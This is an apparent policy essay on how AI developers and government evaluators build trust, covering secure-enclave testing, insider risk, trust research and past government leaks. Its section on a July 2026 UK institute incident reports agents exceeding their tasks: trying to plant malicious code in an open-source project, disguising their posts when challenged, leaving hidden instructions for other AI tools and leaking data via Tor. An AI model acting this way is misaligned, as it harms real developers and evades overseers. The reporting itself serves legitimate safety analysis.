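| Where the model runs | What the company must trust the tester with | What the tester must trust the company with |
|---|---|---|
| The company's servers, over a network | A login and the model's answers | The test questions, and supplying the right model |
| The company's premises | Whatever the testers see and remember, perhaps including the model's inner workings | The test questions, the computers and the building |
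| A copy in a government facility | The weights | Supplying the right model |
| A secure enclave, whose hardware hides each side's data from the other | The results, including any dangerous answers | Supplying the right model |

Testing over a network is the simplest option, but *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that the questions reach the company's servers as readable text. A company can promise not to keep logs, but British testers who obtained a similar promise still entered no classified information.

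An honest company might still accidentally include test questions in its training data, and its next model could then score well because it had already seen them. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test material in about half of 31 models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods are especially poor at protecting testers' secrets.

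Testing on the company's premises allows a closer look at the model without the weights leaving the building, but the testers still have to enter their questions into the company's computers. On-site testing is also slow to arrange. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) lists secure facilities, long legal agreements and limits on questions among the reasons that outside scrutiny is hard to expand.

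If a government facility holds a copy of the model, officials can ask it anything without the company watching, but the company has to rely on them to protect the weights. Trask and colleagues knew of no outside tester that had received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model's weights to keep test questions secret. They add that some testers with close ties to a company have had direct access to weights for other kinds of test.

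### Classified rooms and the August framework

NIST has announced that the US institute's agreements support testing in classified environments, but has not said how the model gets there. If cleared staff typed classified questions into a model on ordinary company servers, the secrets would leave the classified system. The company would therefore have to put a copy of the model on government machines or run it on a system approved for classified work. A company might agree only to the second.

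Nolan reports that under the August 2026 framework, models under review stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them and limits on employees' access. It isn't clear whether these environments are government systems or a locked-down part of the company's own network.

It is also unclear which employees the limits cover. Nolan thought they covered the company's own staff, who could otherwise keep using a powerful model internally while officials examined it. But some of those staff are the engineers who would have to fix any fault the reviewers found, so a complete ban would delay the fix.

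Access logs discourage leaks because officials know that investigators can later check who opened a file. However, if a log also records what the testers typed, anyone who reads it learns the test questions. The company would therefore want more detailed logs than the testers would. To resolve this, the government could keep the full log and give the company only names and times.

### How a secure enclave works

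A secure enclave is a protected environment inside a computer. Its chips encrypt whatever is in memory, so even the owner of the computer can't read it. Trask and colleagues describe how a company and a tester can use one to run a test without showing each other their secrets:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise the chip's digital signature.
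2. One side starts the enclave, usually on a rented cloud computer. The chip creates a new encryption key for the memory and destroys it when the enclave stops.
3. As each layer of software loads, the system calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the hashes to produce an attestation report.
4. The company and the tester each check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they expect. If anything differs, they send no data.
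5. The company sends its weights and the tester sends its questions, both over encrypted connections. They review the code that will process this material, and the enclave runs it only after both approve.
6. The enclave sends the results to whichever side the two have agreed should get them, then shuts down.

The side that rents the computer gets only one extra power, which is to switch the enclave off.

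A company may not want outsiders to read the program that runs its model, but the tester can't approve a program that might leak the test questions. Trask and colleagues suggest letting each side hide parts of its code, provided that software confirms the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

An enclave changes whom the two sides have to trust. They must believe that the chip manufacturer and the cloud provider won't work together against them, and that the software has no serious flaws. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes 28 problems in an enclave-based system at Meta, eight of them severe. In one case, the system loaded some settings after it calculated the hashes. A malicious employee could have used those settings to run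 harmful code while the attestation report still looked correct.

### What the enclave pilots tested

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried the method with Anthropic and the UK institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used public substitutes for both sides' secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, replaced Anthropic's models, and five entries from a public biology dataset replaced the institute's confidential questions.

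A researcher first wrote the test using mock versions of the model and the data. Staff at both organisations then reviewed and approved the code, and the enclave ran it on Microsoft's cloud. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds of that. People spent the rest setting up a five-question test and agreeing to it, so a long evaluation with many changes could need a lot of staff time.

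The pilot showed that a company and a government body could jointly control a test, but not that an enclave could withstand a determined attacker or hold a frontier model. In the test, Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, and the researcher could see the model's whole design. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned that larger systems might leak information through the timing of messages between chips.

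Beers and Toner concluded that companies could no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse outside researchers. That conclusion was premature for frontier models because the pilot had not protected any confidential information. OpenMined later acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot had not reached this central goal.

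In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outside testers had examined Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave. One tester, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used questions that no model had ever processed. The other was Singapore's AI Safety Institute, so a government body has now tested a company's private model without showing the company its questions.

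Google still had a lot of control because it owned the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect all of the code, since removing Google's proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering. The model also ran on a single graphics chip, but the largest models need many connected machines. An intelligence agency with classified questions would probably want a cloud provider that didn't also own the model.

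An enclave is most useful for a fixed set of questions and less convenient for red-teaming, in which testers change their approach after each answer. It also can't stop the results from leaking, because someone has to read them. Once AVERI's staff had decrypted the model's answers to questions on subjects such as chemical weapons and cyber-attacks, the security of those answers depended on AVERI.

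NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and the owners of test data. This work may lead to voluntary standards. NIST has not announced any enclave test of an American frontier model by the US institute.

### Insiders and conflicts of interest

Encryption can't protect information from people who are allowed to read it. If every evaluator who joined the US institute's tests received every report, the company would depend on the least careful evaluator across more than ten agencies to keep its information secret.

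The usual safeguard is to divide information into compartments, so that each person sees only what their task requires. A biologist checking a model's answers about viruses doesn't need its planned release date, and a cyber specialist doesn't need the biologist's transcripts. This also makes a leak easier to trace, since fewer people could have been responsible.

Compartments can make testers miss things. The US institute's attack on ChatGPT Agent depended on combining several weaknesses. If managers had split the work on those weaknesses between teams that couldn't talk to each other, the institute might never have found the attack. Someone senior needs to see the work in all the compartments, but a leak from that person would do the most damage.

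Hiring also makes leaks harder to prevent, because the people best able to test a frontier model have often worked for a frontier developer and may want to work for one again. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the UK institute with bringing top technical talent into government at lower salaries than private companies offer.

Suppose a researcher leaves one developer, spends two years testing its rivals' models for the government, and then returns to industry. She might have been too gentle with her old employer or too harsh with its competitors. Even if she was fair, she can't forget what she learned about the rivals' safeguards, so she could honour every confidentiality agreement and still know which research directions weren't worth trying.

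An institute could bar new staff from testing their former employer's models, make them sell their shares, and require a waiting period before they join another developer. Each rule makes a poorly paid job less attractive. A company is most likely to worry about a tester who has already accepted a job with a competitor, so requiring staff to disclose job offers and removing their access as soon as they do may be more useful than a long waiting period.

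### The UK institute's July 2026 incident

Lending a government a powerful model carries dangers besides leaks. The clearest example is from July 2026, when AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions during cyber tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report*, published the following month, describes the actions.

The institute's staff were comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent has to complete a task such as finding a protected piece of data. They did 122 runs with seven models, and each agent worked inside a sandbox that separated it from the institute's other systems. The staff allowed internet access and disabled the developers' safeguards, both common practice among testers, so that they could measure the models at their most capable.

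| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About one in five Mythos 5 runs involved an unauthorised action. Most of the actions came from one connected effort, and some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind, so this isn't a clean comparison of the models.

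In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent used GitHub, a website where programmers share software, to try to plant malicious code in an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent people files and messages, some containing malicious code, and left hidden instructions for other AI coding tools.

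iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that another agent published its own GitHub login details so that agents attempting the same task could use them. In the single GPT-5.6 Sol run, the agent used public internet services to connect its attack tools.

This went on from 25 to 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, the institute's security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models. The most serious attempts failed, but AISI admitted that several had nearly succeeded.

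The agents had not broken out of the sandbox. They had used the internet access that the staff had given them. The institute found several mistakes in its own work:

- Some of the task instructions contained errors, so the agent wrongly believed that it could succeed only by going beyond the task. But agents also did this in some runs where they had everything they needed.
- Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against real people.
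- The staff had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered this quickly enough as models improved.
- No system was watching the tests as they ran, so the alert came from general security monitoring.

It is hard to tell whether the agents knew their targets were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with poor justification, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser extent.

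The institute promised to control internet access more tightly, add live monitoring that can block an action, and design tests on the assumption that a model may exceed its instructions. It also began checking past evaluations for similar behaviour and planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It paused its riskiest cyber tests in the meantime. On 1 October, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute had made the three changes with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most testing.

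### Competence as a reason for trust

Mayer and colleagues treated ability as specific to an area, and the incident shows why. The UK institute's staff were skilled at finding out what models could do but less skilled at containing them. A developer that trusted the institute to contain models because its vulnerability reports were excellent would have been relying on evidence of a different skill.

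There is no public sign that company secrets leaked, but Anthropic had lent the institute a version of its model with some protections turned off, and strangers on GitHub had to deal with what it did. A developer depends on the tester's engineering as much as on its discretion. A promise of confidentiality wouldn't have helped. An attestation report wouldn't have either, because the agents didn't need to alter the software. Cutting off the agents' internet access would have stopped them, but it would also have made the test less realistic.

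The institute's response is evidence in its favour. Its own staff discovered the problem, contained it quickly and published an account that embarrassed them. A company choosing where to test a dangerous model also has to compare the institute with the alternatives, which had similar problems.

Anthropic found the three Claude incidents it reported in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts from cyber tests. The search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case that had gone unnoticed since January. The UK institute took about three days to notice its own problem. According to Nolan, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also broke into another company's systems after Irregular, a private testing company, misconfigured a test environment. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular's account, traces its customers' disclosures to a single evaluation scenario, so one tester's mistake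 affected more than one developer.

The incident should probably lower a developer's confidence in the institute's containment as it was in July, but not lead the developer to think its own laboratory is safer. It is harder to judge from outside how far the repairs should restore that confidence. The institute reports that it has made the repairs, but a developer would learn more from METR's review or from having its own engineers try to get past the new controls.

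OpenAI responded to the incident by promising to keep working with evaluators, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. Anthropic was more cautious and paused some outside cyber tests. Outsiders can't tell whether doubts about the institute's competence also led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1.

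## Why trust builds slowly and what a leak does to it

A developer that lends a model to a government institute can tell within weeks whether the staff are good testers. It takes far longer to learn whether they keep secrets. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, quote a saying that trust comes on foot but leaves on horseback. Applied to developers and governments, the claim rests on four premises:

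- A company can rarely see officials keeping a secret.
- Each exchange that goes well teaches the company only a little.
- The company's trust is partly in particular people, who leave.
- A betrayal is visible, and it outweighs many successes.

A clean record probably builds confidence slowly. But some arrangements have outlasted the people who made them, and the damage from a leak seems to depend heavily on how officials handle it.

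### Good conduct is hard to see

When officials keep a training method secret, the company sees the same thing it would see if the method had leaked and nobody had noticed yet, for example if a foreign intelligence service had copied a file from a government computer.

Companies see part of how an institute behaves. OpenAI's staff met the British testers about once a week in 2025, so they could notice whether the testers asked for more than they needed or gossiped about other developers. A tester who lets slip one company's secrets will probably let slip another's. But a company can't use these meetings to judge a minister or an intelligence agency that may read the testers' report later.

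A company can also make leaks easier to trace by giving each agency a copy of a document with a few harmless differences in wording, so that a leaked copy shows which agency it came from. This doesn't work if the leaker describes the document instead of copying it, and it can't reveal that an agency has quietly used the contents.

### What one exchange teaches

Suppose a company expects one exchange in ten to end in a leak, and is about as sure of this as if it had seen ten exchanges, one of which leaked. After n more exchanges without a leak, it has in effect seen one leak in 10 + n exchanges, so its estimate falls to 1/(10 + n). Statisticians get the same formula from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence.

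| What has happened | Cases counted | Leaks counted | Estimated chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 10 clean exchanges | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| 40 clean exchanges | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 90 clean exchanges | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Then one leak | 101 | 2 | About 2% |
| Then 99 more clean exchanges | 200 | 2 | 1% |

The company needs 90 exchanges without a leak to lower its estimate of the risk of a leak to 1%, the level at which sharing a very damaging secret became worthwhile in the earlier example. At ten exchanges a year, that would take nine years, longer than either institute has existed. One leak would then double the estimate, and the company would need about another 100 exchanges without a leak to get back to 1%.

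The US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. If none leaked, a company that started from this view and counted them all would put the risk of a leak at about 2%. That would be low enough to share information that would do less harm if leaked, but too high to share the very damaging secret.

The calculation also shows why a leak can outweigh many successes even for a company that feels no resentment. Once the estimate is down to 1%, another clean exchange lowers it by about 0.01 percentage points, while a leak raises it by almost one point. The leak has about a hundred times the effect because the company expected a clean exchange.

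A company that is less sure of its initial estimate would revise it faster. Suppose it also starts by estimating a 10% chance of a leak, but gives this guess only as much weight as a single past case. Nine clean exchanges would lower its estimate to 1%, and one leak would then raise it back to 10%. New partners may therefore gain and lose trust in each other quickly.

Among its many simplifications, the model assumes the company notices every leak. If the company noticed only one in ten, it would need roughly 900 apparently clean exchanges, instead of 90, to reach 1%.

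It also treats all exchanges alike. An official who has protected 90 routine test scores hasn't shown what they would do with a training method worth billions of dollars. A record from calm years is also weak evidence of how a government will act in a crisis, when it has more to gain by breaking its word, as North and Weingast argued about kings at war.

Besides waiting for leaks, a company could have its engineers inspect the institute's computers or, with permission, try to break into them. The company might learn more about the institute's security from a week of this than from 50 exchanges, though it wouldn't learn much about what ministers intend.

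### When the people leave

The US institute's recent history supports the worry about departures. Its new director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, according to ABC News. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. In Britain, Peter Kyle signed the memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025 and had left the technology department by that autumn, and the department itself ceased to exist less than a year later.

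When staff leave, past experience becomes less relevant, so learning slows. If turnover is so high that the company counts only its last 40 exchanges, the model's estimate can't fall below 2%, however long the relationship lasts.

However, Britain tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024, after a general election had replaced the ministers in charge. OpenAI and Anthropic also kept working with the US institute after the change of president in January 2025. The companies must have trusted something besides the original people, or had other reasons to continue.

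Eiser and White suggest that trust can rest on a person's role, which they call role-based trust. A patient may trust an unfamiliar doctor because of the training and supervision behind the job. Similarly, an institute with written rules on who may open a file, and managers who enforce them, can keep some of a developer's trust when its director leaves. Distrust can spread in the same way. In one experiment Eiser and White report, a single doctor's mistake lowered people's trust in doctors generally, though by less than it lowered their trust in that doctor. A serious leak from the British government might therefore make developers more cautious about sharing information with the US government.

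### How much a betrayal weighs

Much of the debate about losing trust goes back to a survey that the psychologist Paul Slovic published in 1993. He gave 103 students 45 short news items about a fictional nuclear power plant. Treating each item as though it were the only event, the students rated how much it would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers (Slovic, 1998, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*).

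Eiser and White report a later reanalysis of all the answers, on a scale from −7 to +7. The bad items lowered trust by 4.73 points on average, and the good ones raised it by 3.07. Falsified records lowered trust the most. A year without problems was one of the good items that raised it least, which fits the idea that people learn little when nothing happens. Giving a local board the power to close the plant raised trust the most. A developer has a similar power when testers use a model on the developer's servers, because it can cut off their access.

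*Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations* (Conchie and Burns, 2008) found the same imbalance in a survey experiment with 393 student nurses. Open communication about risks at work raised their trust in managers by less than a lack of communication lowered it.

But the imbalance isn't universal. White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, separated news about single events from news about policies. They reanalysed Slovic's data and then ran their own study, which used a scale from −3 to +3. The figures are the average size of the effect on trust in the managers of a nuclear plant.

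| Type of news | Good news raises trust by | Bad news lowers trust by |
|---|---|---|
| Single events, Slovic's data | 2.50 | 5.10 |
| Policies, Slovic's data | 3.64 | 4.35 |
| Single events, new study | 0.83 | 1.55 |
| Policies, new study | 1.69 | 1.68 |

In the new study, the imbalance disappeared for policies. An institute might therefore gain more trust by adopting a strict rule on who can read developers' files than by pointing to one occasion when it kept a secret. But the participants had no reason to doubt that the managers would follow their policies, while a developer has to consider whether a new minister will keep the rule.

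Prior opinions mattered too. When White and Eiser told participants that similar events had happened in the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively than nuclear power, good news had a larger effect than bad. People seem to find it easier to believe news that fits what they already think. A developer might blame a leak on one careless employee if it likes the institute, but see the same leak as proof that the institute is unreliable if it dislikes it.

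Honesty about mistakes made a large difference. White and Eiser (2006), in *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers*, compared eight kinds of event, which varied in whether managers had judged a situation dangerous or safe, whether they were right, and whether they had been open about it. According to Eiser and White's account of one such experiment:

- Trust fell sharply only when managers had missed a real danger and concealed it.
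- Missing a danger and admitting it cost them much less.
- Openly reporting a danger that turned out to be a false alarm raised trust, and by more than correctly reporting a real one.

These results suggest that an official who suspects someone has copied a developer's file would usually do better to call the company immediately than to wait for proof, even if it might be a false alarm. Eiser and White caution that they tested only single events and that repeated false alarms would probably wear trust down.

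The AI Security Institute admitted its July 2026 incident and was still publishing analysis of it in late October. The experimental evidence suggests that this openness should have limited the damage to trust. But in September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute might not get to test the two companies' new models. Other press coverage attributes this to a White House request, so it is weak evidence about whether the institute lost the companies' trust because of the incident.

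None of these experiments involved companies deciding whether to share secrets. A student reading one sentence about an imaginary power plant has nothing to lose, whereas a developer has secrets at stake and can have its security team investigate a leak before reacting. The studies give good reason to doubt that every leak destroys trust, but we can't infer from them how large the effect would be for a developer.

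### From the 2023 promises to Mythos

Companies first promised the White House external testing in July 2023, and the US and UK institutes published their first joint test in November 2024. That sixteen-month gap is weak evidence that trust builds slowly, because both governments had to set up an institute, hire scientists and write the tests, which would have taken many months even with complete trust. Some testing also started much sooner. The UK institute tested Gemini Ultra before its launch in February 2024, about three months after the Bletchley Park summit.

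Contacts over Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026 moved much faster. A mistake at Anthropic revealed the model in late March. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning*, a default setting in the company's content management system had made uploaded files public, exposing nearly 3,000 internal documents. They included draft blog posts with two candidate names for the model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). By 16 April, less than three weeks after The Decoder's report, the UK institute had published an evaluation of the model's cyber capabilities.

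In the British case, the danger gave both sides a reason to hurry, and their earlier work together made it possible. The institute had been testing Anthropic's models for almost two years, and it already had working tests and people at the company who would answer its calls. The case therefore doesn't show that urgency can replace trust.

In the United States, need seems to have replaced trust, at least at the Pentagon. Earlier in 2026, the government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to remove certain limits on military use of its models. MeriTalk reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a conference that the department would not use Anthropic as a supplier and had six months to stop using its products. In the same appearance, he called Anthropic's Mythos model a "national security moment" and said the government would use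 it to find and repair flaws in its own systems.

This is cooperation without trust, as Mayer and colleagues define trust. The Pentagon cooperated because it thought it would be more vulnerable without the model, not because it had become more willing to be vulnerable to Anthropic. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned at the same event that a long conflict with the company could become a serious liability for national security.

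Cooperation of this kind can start and stop quickly. In June, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that parts of the NSA could no longer use the newer Mythos 5. Officials may have needed the model as much as before, but the White House had changed its policy.

### The Snowden disclosures

Researchers can use past leaks as a rough test of how companies react, by comparing what the companies shared before and after. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's secret documents. The first articles revealed PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained users' messages from nine internet companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Apple. The companies had acted under legal orders, so their earlier cooperation doesn't show that they trusted the agency.

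In October the Washington Post reported that the NSA and its British counterpart had also been copying data as it travelled between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad, without the companies' knowledge. This probably harmed the relationship more than PRISM did, because the government had been secretly taking the kind of data it could also demand by law.

The companies responded mainly by making themselves harder to spy on. Google sped up its work to encrypt the links between its data centres, and Yahoo and Microsoft announced similar plans. Several companies asked a secret surveillance court for permission to publish more about the orders they received, and reached a settlement in January 2014. In September 2014 Apple changed its phones so it could no longer unlock them for the police.

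The companies also continued to obey legal orders. The leak mostly affected their voluntary decisions, such as how they designed their products and which laws they supported. Apple publicly opposed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in 2015. By August 2021, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had joined a voluntary government programme for planning against cyber-attacks. That suggests trust had partly recovered within eight years, though the companies were winning large government contracts by then.

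Lost trust is hard to separate from commercial pressure in this episode. Foreign customers were threatening to leave American services, so the companies had a strong reason to be seen resisting the NSA, whatever they privately thought of it.

A later leak from the NSA is closer to the danger that frontier models create. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published some of the agency's hacking tools. One of them exploited a flaw in Windows that the NSA had reportedly known about for years. The agency reportedly warned Microsoft after realising it had lost the tool, and Microsoft released a patch a month before the tool became public. Many organisations still hadn't installed the patch in May, when attackers used the flaw to spread the WannaCry malware to hundreds of thousands of computers, including some in British hospitals.

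Microsoft's president publicly criticised governments for stockpiling software flaws. In January 2020 the NSA reported a serious Windows flaw to Microsoft and let the company credit it publicly, for what was widely reported as the first time. This revealed good conduct that would normally have stayed secret. But a developer whose model finds software flaws would want to know how often the NSA reports flaws and how often it keeps them, and outsiders still can't tell.

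### The chemical security breach

From 2007 until July 2023, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards programme required American companies with dangerous chemicals to tell the Department of Homeland Security what they held. Companies the department considered high-risk also had to describe their weaknesses and security plans. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which later helped design the August 2026 framework, stored the submissions.

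An intruder got into the system between 23 and 26 January 2024 through a remote-access product made by Ivanti. CISA had issued an emergency directive about flaws in that product on 19 January. CISA (2024) told companies in a letter that it had found no evidence of stolen data, but that the intruder might have had access to their surveys, vulnerability assessments and security plans.

CISA spotted the activity on 26 January and took the system offline at once, according to its letter to affected individuals, but its letter to companies is dated 20 June, nearly five months later. The system also held personal information on 506,191 people, which companies had submitted for checks against terrorist watch lists. Senator Chuck Grassley asked for the forensic analysis in July 2024 and complained in a later letter that he still hadn't received it.

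Even so, the chemical industry continued to support the programme. Congress had let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023, six months before the breach. In September 2024, two industry groups were still urging Congress to restore it, according to the American Chemistry Council's *ACC, ACD Underscore Value of CFATS Program* (2024).

This is evidence that a breach doesn't have to end support for sharing, but it doesn't show that companies still trusted CISA with their secrets. The law had required them to submit their plans, and they may have wanted the programme back for other reasons, such as checking employees against the watch lists. Because the programme had already expired, we also can't tell whether companies would have written less candid assessments after the breach. A frontier developer with a voluntary agreement could stop submitting anything.

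### OpenAI's 2023 breach

In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stolen details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The hacker reportedly did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government and did not consider the theft a threat to national security.

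This concerns the government's trust in OpenAI, whose executives had made a judgement about national security that officials with access to foreign intelligence might have been better placed to make. If the executives had been wrong, officials would have lost more than a year in which to respond. Such an error would also have been the kind of concealed mistake that did the most damage in White and Eiser's experiments.

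Eight weeks after the article appeared, the US institute announced its memorandum with OpenAI. The breach may have led officials to ask for stricter terms, but the memorandum is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell. The institute needed access to OpenAI's models because it could hardly have tested frontier AI properly without one of the leading developers.

### Leaks from the AI institutes

Nobody has publicly reported that either institute leaked a developer's confidential information, as of December 2026. A few events came close in one way or another:

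- Data left one of the UK institute's testing systems during the July 2026 incident, though AISI's account mentions no loss of company material.
- In April 2026, AISI (2026) reported that an AI agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. This was a deliberate experiment. It suggests that a model could learn a tester's secrets during a test, even if nobody at the developer is reading the questions.
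- The text of the Commerce Department's June 2026 notice restricting Anthropic's models reportedly leaked, according to the America First Policy Institute. That was a government document, and it isn't clear who released it.

People close to the US institute talk to journalists. The reports about White House supervision of its staff, and most public details of the August 2026 framework, came from unnamed people. So far they have revealed how the government is organised and what it has asked for, which is less sensitive than a training method or a jailbreak. A developer might still wonder whether someone willing to talk about those things would also reveal its technical secrets.

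The lack of known leaks is only mildly reassuring, because the institutes have existed for only about three years and a leak could have gone undiscovered. A leak can also be hard to trace. If Anthropic's documents about Mythos had reached the press after government testers had seen the model, the company might have suspected the testers before it found the wrong setting in its own system that exposed them. Companies therefore need to know how often they leak their own secrets before they can judge how much risk a government adds.

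### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been reporting their own mistakes to a government agency for fifty years. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain six weeks earlier after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA.

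The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to punish people who used it. Many pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no such power, began running the system on the FAA's behalf. It works like this:

1. Someone who has seen or made a mistake sends NASA a report, with their name and contact details on a separate strip.
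2. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the person to ask questions.
3. They send the strip back without keeping a copy and remove other details that could identify anyone.
4. NASA puts the anonymous report in a public database and alerts the aviation authorities to urgent hazards.

FAA rules also bar the agency from using the reports to punish people, except for accidents and crimes, which the system doesn't cover. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, a person who reported it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, provided the violation was unintentional and they have had a clean record for the past five years.

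NASA says it has received more than two million reports without ever revealing a reporter's identity. In the updating model, a record like that would bring the estimated risk close to zero. But the first pilots to report had no such record, so they had to judge the system by its design, which gave them several reasons to take part. The recipient couldn't punish them, it soon had no names left to leak, and reporting could protect their licences.

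Governments could copy some of this for AI. A developer could send its incident reports to a body outside the Commerce Department, because that department can restrict exports of its models. Anonymity would be much harder to arrange than it is for pilots, thousands of whom might have made the same mistake on the same approach. Only a handful of companies could have trained a frontier model, and a description of what the model did may be enough to identify the company. A report containing instructions for producing a virus would also be dangerous to publish, even with the company's name removed.

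## How political disputes change what companies will share

NASA's reporting system works partly because the people who read a pilot's report can't suspend the pilot's licence. American frontier AI developers have no such separation, because the government that tests their models also buys them and can restrict who uses them. Officials could therefore damage a company by using its information to justify a penalty, even if they kept that information secret.

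Political reliability here means that officials keep their promises about how they will treat a company and its information, even after the company has a dispute with their leaders.

### The new administration in 2025

When Trump took office in January 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had been working with the US institute for about five months, under agreements with Biden's officials. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick criticized the earlier approach when he renamed the institute that June, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). He promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

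The administration presented this as good news for companies. But a developer might still have worried that it had given sensitive information to officials whose work the new leaders disparaged, and that those leaders now controlled that information.

The companies did not act as if they were very worried. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institute some of their deepest access that summer. Anthropic's other government work also grew, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August the company agreed to supply a government version of Claude to all three branches. But this was an easy test of political reliability, because the new leaders had criticised the institute's old purpose without penalising any company.

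### The dispute over military use

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on military use of Claude and to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. Anthropic also believed that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

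Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. The California court found that Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company.

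A supply-chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems. Former defence and intelligence officials protested that Congress had meant the designation for companies controlled by foreign adversaries (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*).

The Pentagon held that no supplier should be able to "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses. Michael wrote in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* reported that at a court hearing in May, the government's lawyer suggested the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

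Anthropic replied that it could not access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and could not see the prompts the military entered. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version before using it. Amodei had also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### Cooperation as evidence

Some of the Pentagon's evidence came from Anthropic's ordinary dealings with the government and its contractors:

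- In a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon could call them to request an exception to one of the two restrictions. Michael later cited this as a demand for an "approval role" in military decisions.
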